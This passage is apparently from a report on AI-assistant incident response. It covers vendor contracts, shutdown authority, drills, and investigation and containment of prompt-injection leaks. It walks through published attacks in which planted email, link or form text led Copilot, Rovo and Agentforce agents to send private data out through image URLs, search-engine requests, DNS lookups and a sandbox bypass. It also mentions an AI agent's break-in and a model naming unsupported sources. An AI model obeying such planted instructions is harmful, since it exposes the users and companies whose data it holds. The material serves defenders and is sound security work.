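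A contract should settle how the deployer and provider will exchange evidence. It should state which records the deployer can get, how far back they go and how quickly the provider will deliver them. It should also require the provider to suspend routine deletion on request, since a 30-day deletion schedule can run out while lawyers discuss access. US agencies have a particular reason to ask for speed, because Vought's rules cover systems that contractors run for them. In a suspected compromise, agencies must give logs to CISA and the FBI on request, within the requested time as far as practicable.

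The contract should also name a security contact. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) cautions that standard vendor support will not recognise a model producing inconsistent outputs as a security incident. It recommends agreeing in advance when to escalate, finding contacts who can tell prompt injection from model drift, and setting separate response times for AI security events and outages.

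The contract should state the notice period in hours and say when it starts. If it starts only when the provider has confirmed a breach, the deployer may hear nothing during weeks of investigation, so it is better to start it when the provider reasonably suspects one. The deployer should also ask for notice before the provider changes or retires a model version, because investigators may want to test an attack on the version that was running at the time. A small company often has to accept a large provider's standard terms, but it can still read them before an incident, keep its own logs and find the contact address for the provider's security team.

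### Who may switch it off

A deployer can't take a provider's model offline, but it can stop sending requests or revoke its own key. It should give each assistant a separate key, because revoking a shared key stops every assistant that uses it. Engineers need separate switches for tools and data sources so they can turn off outgoing mail, for example, without shutting down document search. Clean copies of the system prompt, settings and document index let them restore an assistant to a known state. CoSAI advises testing restoration regularly.

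The framework's responsibility table assigns people to five activities. "Responsible" means doing the work, and "accountable" means answering for the decision.

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
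| Take a model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate externally | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Write the post-mortem | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The incident commander decides whether to take a model offline, an engineer does it, and the lawyers advise. Waiting for legal advice on a Sunday night could leave the model running for hours, so the lawyers should agree beforehand on when the commander may act first and call them afterwards.

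CoSAI offers the table as an example to adapt, and most deployers will need to adapt it. It has no column for the security analyst who sees the first alert, or for the business manager whose work depends on the assistant. A company that bought its assistant may not have an AI engineer. The table also has no row for switching off a single tool, often the first thing a responder wants to do. A sensible rule is to let the analyst on duty disable a tool or data source at once and tell the commander afterwards, since an engineer can turn it back on if the alarm was false. The commander should still decide whether to stop the whole assistant. The business manager should have a fallback ready, such as staff who can send order confirmations by hand.

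In an early release of poll results, ISACA (2026) found that 56 per cent of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Another 32 per cent thought they could do it within an hour, and 7 per cent expected to take longer. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12 per cent said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly.

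These figures describe what respondents knew. A privacy officer may not know about a switch that the engineers use every week, so the 56 per cent may include organisations that have one. A switch is still of little use to an incident commander if nobody on duty knows about it. The questions about halting a system also don't measure how many organisations have a response plan written for AI.

### Exercises and paper plans

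In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through an invented one. CoSAI recommends holding an exercise every quarter, with a different type of scenario each time and participants from several departments. For scenarios, the Isle of Man centre suggests a prompt injection, a data disclosure and a compromised connector (the link between an assistant and a data source).

An exercise for the sales assistant could begin at 17:40 on a Friday, when a customer forwards an email containing another customer's invoice. The facilitator asks who takes the call, who can open the prompt log and who may turn off outgoing mail. Twenty minutes later, the facilitator adds that the log contains only the employee's question, or that the provider's security contact has left the company. Participants should have to name a person and a phone number, not just the security team.

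CoSAI also recommends technical drills, because talking through the steps can't prove that a switch works. In these drills, staff analyse logs, test containment and recovery, and measure how long they take. For example, an engineer can turn off the mail tool on a test copy of the assistant and check that a message fails to send.

TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* describes a 2026 survey of 600 senior security decision-makers by Sygnia, an incident response firm. Almost all of their organisations (99 per cent) had a formal response plan, but 73 per cent of the leaders would not be fully ready to carry it out if a major attack came the next day. According to the article, decisions about authority and rehearsed escalation are most often missing. Sygnia sells help with such problems. The survey also covers incident response in general, so it can't show how plans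 for AI incidents compare.

Official deadlines don't guarantee readiness. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for advanced logging under the previous federal rules, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The agencies blamed a lack of staff, technical difficulties and limits on sharing threat information.

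An outsider can check whether a response plan exists only on paper without waiting for an attack. One sign is an inventory older than the newest assistant. A better test is to choose one of the assistant's answers from last month and ask the team who requested it, what the model received, which documents it drew on and what the assistant did next. If the team needs a week to answer, or finds that the log never held the retrieved passages, the plan depends on evidence that won't be available when it's needed. Under CISA's guidance, agencies also check whether they can detect when logging has degraded. An examiner can test this by having someone stop a test assistant's logs without telling the security team, then counting the days until anyone notices.

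## Published cases of data leaking through prompt injection

Most public knowledge of prompt injection leaks comes from researchers who attacked a product in a test, told its vendor and published after the fix. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough published detail to compare: three in Microsoft 365 Copilot, one in Atlassian's Rovo and one in Salesforce's Agentforce. None has a known victim. The October 2026 theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was a real attack that involved one of the company's own AI tools, but published accounts don't establish that prompt injection played a part.

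### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's material, which can include the user's mailbox, OneDrive files and Teams chats, as well as internal SharePoint sites. Only employees can ask it questions, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email when it looks for an answer.

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research arm, found that a single email could make Copilot leak data. Aim Labs describes the attack in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). The attacker emails instructions to an employee, who doesn't need to open the message. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot's search picks up the email as relevant, and the model follows the instructions. It takes sensitive information from its context and writes it into the web address of an image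 in its answer. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends the information to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had defences against each of these steps. A filter looked for injected instructions but let the email through because it read like ordinary correspondence addressed to a person. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed some ways of writing them. The browser could load images only from an approved list of sites, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, recommends tightening all three defences. It also proposes tracking where each piece of text came from and using that to limit what the text can reach, which would have helped even after the filter failed.

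Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything, though they do have to use Copilot. The data leaks when the employee asks Copilot a question, which may be weeks after the email arrived, so an investigator who searches only the mail from the day of the leak could miss the cause. The employee might not notice anything, because Aim Labs was able to make Copilot omit the email from its cited sources.

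The attack exposed whatever was in Copilot's context: the chat history, the documents it had retrieved and preloaded details such as the user's name. This was less than the whole mailbox, but an attacker could collect more data as the user asked further questions.

Ravia knew of no setting that customers' administrators could have used to prevent the attack, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Aim had reported the flaw in January and, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 11 June, released the details only after Microsoft had fixed it. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Aim Labs knew of no affected customers. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed there were none, but doesn't explain how Microsoft checked.

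### SearchLeak and ReLeak

Varonis Threat Labs, the research team of a data security company, published SearchLeak on 15 June 2026. In this attack on Copilot's Enterprise Search, an employee clicks a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, and Copilot treats the attacker's text in that address as the employee's question. The Next Web describes two further bugs that let the results leak. One was a timing flaw in the software that cleans up an answer before display, and the other let an attacker make Bing, Microsoft's search engine, send a request to an address the attacker chose.

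*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), Varonis's own account, lists emails, meeting details and login codes among the data at risk. An attacker who already has an employee's password could use a fresh login code to get into the account. The Hacker News judged in *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) that anti-phishing tools were unlikely to flag the link, because it led to a real Microsoft site. A prompt log may also mislead investigators by attributing the attacker's words to the employee, because those words entered Copilot as the employee's own question.

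Microsoft called the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, critical but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) links Microsoft's lower score to the click that the attack requires, and the arithmetic agrees. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces the settings Microsoft chose. With those settings, CVSS version 3.1 adds two terms and rounds the total up to one decimal place:

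- Impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, for a serious loss of confidentiality with no damage to integrity or availability.
- Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *u*, where *u* is 0.62 if the victim has to do something and 0.85 if not.

The scores of 6.5 and 7.5 differ only because of whether the attack is judged to need a click. Exploitability is 2.835 if it does, giving a total of 6.430 that rounds up to 6.5, and 3.887 if it doesn't, giving a total of 7.482 that rounds up to 7.5.

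Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers at the beginning of June, and customers didn't have to install anything. ThreatCluster, which collects security reports, found no evidence of exploitation. The sources don't include the date Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft, but Microsoft had reserved the CVE number by 30 April, so it probably knew of the flaw by then.

In August Varonis published another set of Copilot flaws, called CoSnitch. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, CoSnitch combined malicious links with text planted in the assistant's memory. Closing the chat might therefore not end such an attack.

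ReLeak became public on 3 December 2026, in a post by Simonovich (2026), *ReLeak*. It comes from the team that found EchoLeak, which now works as Cato AI Labs after the security company Cato Networks bought Aim. Once again an unread email carries the instructions, and Copilot retrieves it when the employee asks a normal question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes three ways in which the data could then leave:

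- Copilot put it in the address of an image, which Bing fetched (CVE-2026-124115).
- Copilot saved it in a link inside a new Office or PDF file, and Microsoft's background processing later followed the link (CVE-2026-124132).
- Copilot ran code that sent it straight to an outside server (CVE-2026-78501).

Copilot runs such code in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network access, but the researchers got around the restriction. Microsoft rated this flaw critical and scored it 8.6. Faisal gives no scores for the other two, whose CVE records were still empty when the findings were published.

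Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the generated-files flaw on 11 November and the image-route flaw on 15 November. The sandbox fix took between 28 and 50 days, and the image fix between 87 and 109. Cato knew of no exploitation. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the same report and fix dates, taken from the news site BleepingComputer.

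### RovoBlast and SalesBleed

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across the company's project-tracking and document software. It can also connect to services such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, so it may reach data held by several suppliers. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that Varonis could put text into Rovo's chat through a link, much as in SearchLeak. Varonis had already found the same weakness in Microsoft Copilot in January 2026 and named it Reprompt.

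Data could leave Rovo through a normal feature, its research agent, which browses the web in several steps without supervision. In a single run, the agent could retrieve internal material, rework it and post it on an outside site. The audit trail looked like ordinary research, so a responder would have to examine what the agent sent as well as the sites it visited.

Varonis presented the work at the DEF CON security conference, then published its analysis on 7 August 2026. Atlassian had fixed the flaw by the time Mascellino's article appeared three days later. The article doesn't include a severity score or the date Varonis reported the flaw. Customers can't fully remove Rovo from an Atlassian environment, and Varonis advised them to keep legal, personnel, finance and incident response files where Rovo can't access them. Incident response files are easy to forget, and an attacker who could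 read them would learn how far the investigation had got.

SalesBleed targeted Salesforce's Agentforce agents through a web form and required no email or click. Companies that use Salesforce can put a form on their website for potential customers, and each submission becomes a record in the customer database. Zenity Labs, an AI security research team, showed that an outsider could put instructions in the form and that an agent would follow them when it later processed the record during routine work. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent could then collect company names, deal sizes and other customer data.

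The data left through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up the addresses of websites. A lookup can carry data in the requested name, even if no page loads. This route evaded a Salesforce control that removed untrusted links from the agent's output. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August, and Zenity published on 24 September. Poireault gives no severity score.

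The agent's tools gave it access to more data than in EchoLeak. Zenity asked for company names and deal sizes in its test, but the agent could query any record its tool had permission to read, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. The documents already in the agent's context would therefore be only part of what it could have sent.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, used EchoLeak as an example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can influence and a way to send data out. The systems in all five cases combined these three features, which leave a system open to this kind of theft.

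| Case | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Mail, files, Teams chats | Email | Image request through a Teams service |
| SearchLeak | Mail, calendar, indexed files | Text in a link | Request made by Bing |
| ReLeak | Mail, chats, files | Email | Image fetched by Bing, link in a new file, or code |
| RovoBlast | Atlassian content and connected services | Text in a link | Web research agent |
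| SalesBleed | Customer records | Public web form | DNS lookup |

Zenity's researchers drew up much the same list independently of the Copilot work. They warned that any agent has "the same three ingredients" if it reads records from outsiders, displays links or images, and has tools that can access sensitive data.

Aim Labs preferred a narrower category, "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia argued that defenders need specific categories to build specific protections. He cited the stack overflow, a type of memory error, as a precedent. Engineers developed a dedicated safeguard for it once they had separated it from a wider class of bugs. Willison thought the new term was unnecessary because he saw nothing new in the pattern.

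The trifecta helps a deployer decide which assistants need attention before an incident, because an inventory can record all three conditions. The scope violation is useful later, when an analyst can search logs for signs of it, such as an outside email that refers to the recipient's other messages or documents. Such a reference would justify a closer look but wouldn't be a reliable alarm, since an ordinary customer might also write "see my previous message".

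Removing any one of the three conditions should stop this kind of leak. An email assistant needs private data and messages from strangers, so the obvious choice is to block the ways data can leave. ReLeak shows how hard that is. Copilot had gained the ability to create files and run code, and each new ability gave data another route out. A customer who relied on the documentation, which said the sandbox had no network access, would have wrongly believed that one of those routes was closed.

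In SearchLeak and two of the three ReLeak attacks, a Microsoft service made the request that carried the data out, and in EchoLeak a Microsoft service relayed it. A company watching its own network might have seen only traffic to Microsoft, which is normal for any Copilot customer. Evidence of the final step would then be in Microsoft's logs.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An injected instruction can make an assistant delete files or give a false summary without sending data anywhere, so an assistant that can't send data out is still vulnerable to other prompt injection attacks.

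### Research and real attacks

Headlines often make these demonstrations look like crimes. TechRadar headlined its article on ReLeak *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* and described a "campaign" to steal data from victims (Fadilpašić, 2026). The "hackers" were Cato's researchers, who reported their findings to Microsoft. Windows Central headlined its article on SearchLeak *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, although the page's description credits researchers (Okemwa, 2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type. In their title, the phrase refers to a commercial product in everyday use, but a hurried reader could easily think it means that criminals had used the flaw.

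A responder who receives such a headline from a manager should find out who carried out the attack and whose data they took. The dates and scores can then help the responder determine whether the flaw was still open.

| Case | Found by | Reported | Fixed | Published | CVSS | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Labs | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | June 2025 | 9.3 | None |
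| SearchLeak | Varonis | No date given | Early June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 6.5 or 7.5 | None |
| ReLeak | Cato AI Labs | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September, 11 and 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 8.6 for the code route | None |
| RovoBlast | Varonis | No date given | By 10 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | None given | None reported |
| SalesBleed | Zenity Labs | June 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 24 September 2026 | None given | None reported |

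Vulnerability records sometimes include an assessment of exploitation, but it can be out of date. For another Copilot injection flaw, CVE-2026-26133, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that CISA entered "Exploitation: none" on 16 March, three days after the record appeared, so the entry reflects only what CISA knew by then. In its record for SearchLeak, Microsoft marked exploit code as "unproven" on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published a working demonstration.

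Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. This is a good reason for deployers to prepare, but it doesn't establish that anyone has lost data to such tools. The same month, Infosecurity Magazine ran the headline "Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents".

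Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke the security of AI agents in about ten days in July 2026. One of these attacks hijacked an assistant without prompt injection. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake the user's click to start built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and so make it read the user's email and documents. Claude for Chrome accepted the fake click as real, which is an ordinary software flaw, so an investigator would have found no planted text in the emails.

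### The Binance AI tool

Attackers took money from Binance on 29 October 2026. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) and Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) both report the company's explanation that the attackers used sham job interviews, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) adds that the attackers had controlled engineers' computers for months and used an internal AI tool to reach the systems that manage the exchange's wallets. Unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours.

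These accounts don't establish how the attackers directed the tool. Because they controlled an engineer's computer, they could have typed requests themselves or used the engineer's access tokens, and the tool would have treated them as the engineer. That would be misuse of stolen access, not prompt injection. They could also have planted instructions in code or documents the tool was going to read, which would be indirect prompt injection. The first explanation is simpler, but it is still a guess.

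*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. Any company would do this after intruders had spent months on its engineers' machines, whatever had happened to the AI tool, so the repairs don't show which explanation is right. Determining that would require a record of the text the tool received and where that text came from.

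Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames "vibe coding" in the headline, the practice of having AI write software with little human checking. This might explain why engineers had a powerful AI tool on their computers, but it doesn't identify the attackers' method. The security executive Ori Segal, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argued that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, deployers should worry about what an internal assistant lets an intruder do, even if the assistant is well protected against planted text.

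For now the theft is strong evidence that attackers will use a company's AI tools once they are inside. It shouldn't be counted as a prompt injection attack.

### Gaps in the public record

All five demonstrations come from companies that sell security products or services. Their researchers found real flaws, which the vendors fixed, but they also had reason to pick well-known products and describe the results dramatically. Ravia ends the account of EchoLeak by recommending Aim's own protection against such attacks, and Taler calls Copilot a "Data Exfiltration Weapon" in the title. Three of the five cases concern Copilot, but that may reflect how many researchers test it and doesn't show that it is less secure than assistants nobody has examined.

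Vendors also influence what becomes public. Researchers in these cases generally waited for a fix before publishing, so a list of published cases leaves out flaws that vendors are still repairing or have decided not to repair. A company that suffers a real leak may not want to publicise it, and whether it must tell anyone depends on the law and its contracts. Demonstrations therefore probably make up a larger share of published cases than of all cases.

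What "no known exploitation" means depends on who looked and what they could see. Aim Labs and Cato could say that they had heard of no victims, but they couldn't search Microsoft's logs. Microsoft could search for the routes the researchers had reported, but might miss an attacker who used different wording or another way to send the data out. A deployer could check its own records if it still had them. A company that learned of EchoLeak from the news on 11 June 2025 and kept 90 days of logs could look back only to 13 March. Aim had reported the flaw roughly six weeks before that, or earlier.

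The delay was similar with ReLeak. Cato published 127 days after its first report to Microsoft, so a customer with 90 days of logs couldn't examine the whole period between that report and publication. The flaws may also have existed for some time before Cato found them.

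## Investigating and containing a prompt-injection leak

Responders often start with an alert that doesn't show who was affected, or a complaint with no obvious cause. They have to decide what to copy and what to switch off before they understand the attack.

### Detection

Input classifiers, models that judge whether a text contains an injection, can give the earliest warning because they check an email before the assistant acts on it. However, they miss some attacks and flag some harmless text. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 60 open-ended tasks in which agents also met helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying. Injections succeeded in 37.8 per cent of tests against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and in 27.2 per cent when a classifier called PromptGuard2 screened what the agent read. Another classifier, ProtectAI,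 cut the figure to 0.9 per cent, but the agent then completed none of its tasks, even when it was not under attack, because the classifier could not distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones.

Those tests used classifiers to block text. A team that uses them only for alerts keeps the assistant working but has to read the false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 20,000 emails a company receives each day, the team has 200 false alarms to read daily. Wording is also becoming a weaker clue to an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so a hostile email may look like an ordinary request from a supplier.

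Odd tool calls can reveal an attack regardless of how it is worded. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends watching for failed calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking for a burst of refusals followed by a request that succeeds. An attacker who rehearsed on their own copy of the product would produce neither pattern. An attack like EchoLeak, in which the model leaked data through an image URL, also would not show up in tool logs.

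An outbound request to an unfamiliar address is stronger evidence, but the data may already have left by the time anyone sees the alert. The company's network logs also won't include requests from the provider's own servers, which is how the data got out in SearchLeak.

Employees sometimes notice things that no rule anticipated, such as an answer that cites an email from a stranger. But a careful attacker leaves nothing on the screen for them to report. A researcher who reports a flaw may explain it in full, but can't see whether anyone else has used it against the company. The security team should ask for the dates, accounts and server addresses of the researcher's tests, so that it can tell the tests apart from a real attack in its logs.

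### What to copy and what to stop first

CoSAI advises responders to make forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft's advice on AI incidents puts containment before investigation. Responders can mostly follow both by checking whether each containment step destroys evidence. Turning off a mail tool or blocking outbound requests leaves the prompts, documents and memory unchanged, so the analyst on duty can do either immediately. Clearing memory, deleting an email or rebuilding a search index should wait until the copies are made. If data is still leaking and only a reset seems likely to stop it, the team can suspend the whole assistant while copying the evidence.

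The copy should include:

- the full prompts, raw outputs and tool calls of the suspect sessions
- the planted email or document in its original form, with the sender and delivery details
- the assistant's memory, with the date of each note
- the search index, and the system prompt and permissions in force at the time

Memory is the easiest of these to lose. A planted instruction can make the assistant save a note that misleads it in later sessions, and that note may be the only explanation for what happened in them. If the help desk resets the assistant as a precaution, it deletes this evidence. The search index often keeps its own copy of a document's text, which can show what the assistant could find on the day of the leak, even if someone has since edited the original.

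The response team should record who made each copy and when, along with a hash of each file, so that a court or an auditor can check that nobody altered the files. The team should log each containment action the same way, because an investigator may otherwise later mistake the team's own changes for the attacker's.

CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection begins with a scan of user input, retrieved documents and agent settings for known hostile templates. If the hostile text came from the user, responders suspend the session and call a human reviewer. If it came from a retrieved document, they filter the document, rank it lower or remove content. If it came from an agent's settings, they take the agent offline. They then alert the security team and record the incident. The playbook has no step for copying evidence, although CoSAI's own general guidance calls for one, and a responder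 could remove a hostile passage before the security team hears about it. The playbook also ends if the scan finds no known template, so responders would close the case on a newly worded attack. A company using the playbook should copy evidence before removing anything, and should send an analyst any case in which the assistant behaved suspiciously but the scan found nothing.

### Containment by type of system

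CoSAI matches containment measures to five types of system. The last column below adds what users are likely to lose.

| System | CoSAI's measures | Lost service |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Validate input, filter content, lower the temperature | Some legitimate questions and answers |
| Model with memory | Isolate sessions, purge conversation history, reset memory | Saved notes and preferences |
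| Model with document retrieval | Quarantine the data source, check retrieved results | Answers that depend on that source |
| Agent | Disable tools, tighten authorisation | Actions, though the agent may still answer questions |
| Agent with document retrieval | Combine the measures above | Depends on the combination |

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Lowering it makes the model more predictable, but no safer if the model still follows instructions planted in its input, so this should be the last step in containing a leak.

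Quarantining a source disrupts little work if the team knows which folder contains the planted text. If the team knows only that the text came by email, it can hide all outside mail from the assistant for a few hours, and employees can still search internal messages. Disabling a tool also has a limited effect on work, but data may leave by another route, as it could in ReLeak.

Blocking outbound links and requests works even when nobody has found the planted text. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a ready-made version, an optional mode that turns off certain tools by fixed rule, regardless of the model's output, and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, users also lose agent mode and deep research, and OpenAI still doesn't guarantee that data can't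 get out. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of an answer. A company that blocks outbound requests should therefore tell employees not to rely on the assistant's answers until it has removed the planted text.

The assistant may also hold access tokens for connected services, such as a calendar or a customer database. If a token may have leaked, the team should revoke it immediately, because a thief can use it without the assistant. Even if a token hasn't leaked, revoking it quickly disconnects the assistant from that service. Meghnagi and colleagues argue that a team that can revoke tokens in minutes, without redeploying the application, can respond precisely instead of causing an outage. After a revocation, employees may have to sign in again, and scheduled jobs may fail.

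The team can safely clear memory once it has a copy. If the dates on the stored notes are reliable, the team can delete only those written since the planted text arrived. A full reset is simpler but loses months of employees' saved preferences.

Taking the assistant offline makes sense when the team can't work out how data is leaving, or when the assistant can take irreversible actions, such as making payments. Taking an internal search tool offline for a morning usually does little harm. Stopping a customer-facing assistant that takes orders is harder, and the decision may depend on whether staff can take the orders themselves.

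Microsoft divides its own response into three stages. In the first hour, it blocks known bad inputs and restricts access. Over the next 24 hours, it looks for related cases and widens the blocks. After that, it changes the classifiers or the model.

### An invented case: one email in 400 mailboxes

In this invented example, a company's AI assistant searches employees' email and shared files, and its answers can display images from the web. At 09:00 on Monday, an outsider's email containing hidden instructions reaches 400 mailboxes. At 14:00 on Wednesday, the network team sees that an employee's browser requested an image from an unfamiliar server while displaying one of the assistant's answers.

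The analyst on duty blocks web images in all answers, which disrupts employees' work very little. The analyst then copies the evidence and hides the email from the assistant's search. In the 53 hours between the email's arrival and the alert, the 400 employees held 6,000 sessions with the assistant. The team has to find out which of those sessions leaked data.

| Count | What it means | Evidence | Assumption if the evidence is missing |
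|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mailboxes | The email arrived | Mail delivery log | Any mailbox the assistant can search may contain it |
| 37 sessions | The assistant retrieved the email | Log of retrieved documents | Any of the 6,000 sessions may have used it |
| 5 sessions | A browser contacted the attacker's server | Web traffic log, matched to sessions by user and time | Any of the 37 may have leaked data |
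| 4 sessions | The request carried customer data, or may have | Full web addresses and raw outputs | All 5 leaked everything in the model's context |

The email could not affect the model until the model received it. The 37 sessions belong to at most 37 employees, so for at least 363 of the 400, the assistant never retrieved the email.

That count depends on a table that is easy to lose when exporting logs. The assistant's log might list its sources as "input 3" or "input 7", with the table linking each number to an actual email or file. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave AI models saved logs from a simulated banking agent, without such a table, and asked which records the agent had cited. In 28 cases the answer required the missing table, but Claude Sonnet named a source anyway in 26 of them. It was right in 22, which makes the problem worse in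 practice, because guesses that are usually right are easy to mistake for findings. If the company has lost its table, it should report that it can't establish which sessions used the email, unless the stored prompts contain the email's text.

Only five of the 37 sessions show a request to the attacker's server. In the other 32, the model may have ignored the instruction or sent data by a route the company's network log doesn't cover. In an afternoon, an analyst can read the 32 raw outputs for links and image addresses and check the tool calls. The company should also ask the provider whether its servers made any requests for those sessions. If these checks find nothing, the company can reasonably record that the 32 sessions received the attack but show no sign of a leak.

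The team then reads the five requests. Three of the web addresses contain customers' names and order values, and a fourth contains only the attacker's own text. The traffic log cut the fifth address short, and the software failed to save the raw output for that session. The company therefore has to assume that all twelve documents in the model's context at the time leaked. The people to notify are the customers named in the data, and the time limit for telling them may already have started.

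During one of the 37 sessions, the assistant copied text from the email into a note in its memory. Two later sessions loaded the note without retrieving the email, so neither appears in the log of retrieved documents. The team finds them by searching its copy of the memory for the email's text, which brings the number of exposed sessions to 39. Neither session contacted the attacker's server.

If one log were missing, the company would have to investigate more widely, though the other logs could partly make up for it. Without the log of retrieved documents, it could still find the five sessions through the web traffic log, but it couldn't rule out a leak by another route in the rest of the 6,000. Without the web traffic log, it could search the raw outputs of the 37 sessions for image addresses. If it had neither log and had stored only employees' questions, it would know little more than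 who received the email, and would have to treat everything the assistant could open for those 400 people as possibly exposed.

### Tracing an unknown source and using AI on the evidence

The invented case is easy in one respect, because the team finds the email quickly. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an investigation that starts with only a wrong answer. GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, had produced a report with false information. Using the agent's log, the analyst ruled out a hallucination and manipulated web pages, which left a poisoned document in the agent's knowledge base. But the log recorded the agent's activity only in general terms, such as planning or searching, and not the function calls that loaded each file. The analyst found 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside text and could rule out only 377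 of them from the log. Checking the remaining 1,518 by hand would have taken hours.

Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that groups these calls by the kind of source they read, so an analyst can ask for only those that read the knowledge base. It found the right call in all eight test incidents, across five applications. It needs the application's source code, which a company that bought its assistant may not have, and it doesn't cover agents in which the model decides what to do next. Even after finding the call, the analyst can identify the poisoned file only if the software logged which file the call opened. If it didn't, the developers at least learn where to add that log entry.

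AI can speed up an investigation when there are too many records for people to read. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. The forensic problem was similar to that of a prompt-injection leak, though the break-in wasn't one. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its analysis agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own servers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and vetting such a model before an incident.

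Text in the evidence can also inject prompts into the investigator's AI tool. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) planted text on a device that an AI-assisted forensic system then analysed. The text changed a reported conclusion in one demonstration, caused a file to be written to the analyst's computer in another and caused network traffic in a third. The possible harm depends on the tool's permissions. A tool that can only read may reach a false conclusion, and one that can also reach the network may alert the attacker or send out case data.

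An investigator should therefore give the tool a copy of the evidence, no network access and no permission to write files outside its workspace. A person should check its important findings against the original records. That person also needs to read the text the model received as well as the email as it appears on screen, because a model can read white text on a white background that a person wouldn't see. Filters that look for instructions won't catch a planted sentence that only makes a false claim about who did what, because it contains no instruction.

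### Can prompt injection be fixed?

Installing a patch eradicates most software flaws, but David C argues that a patch may never eradicate prompt injection. Developers prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from a user's text. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text before it.

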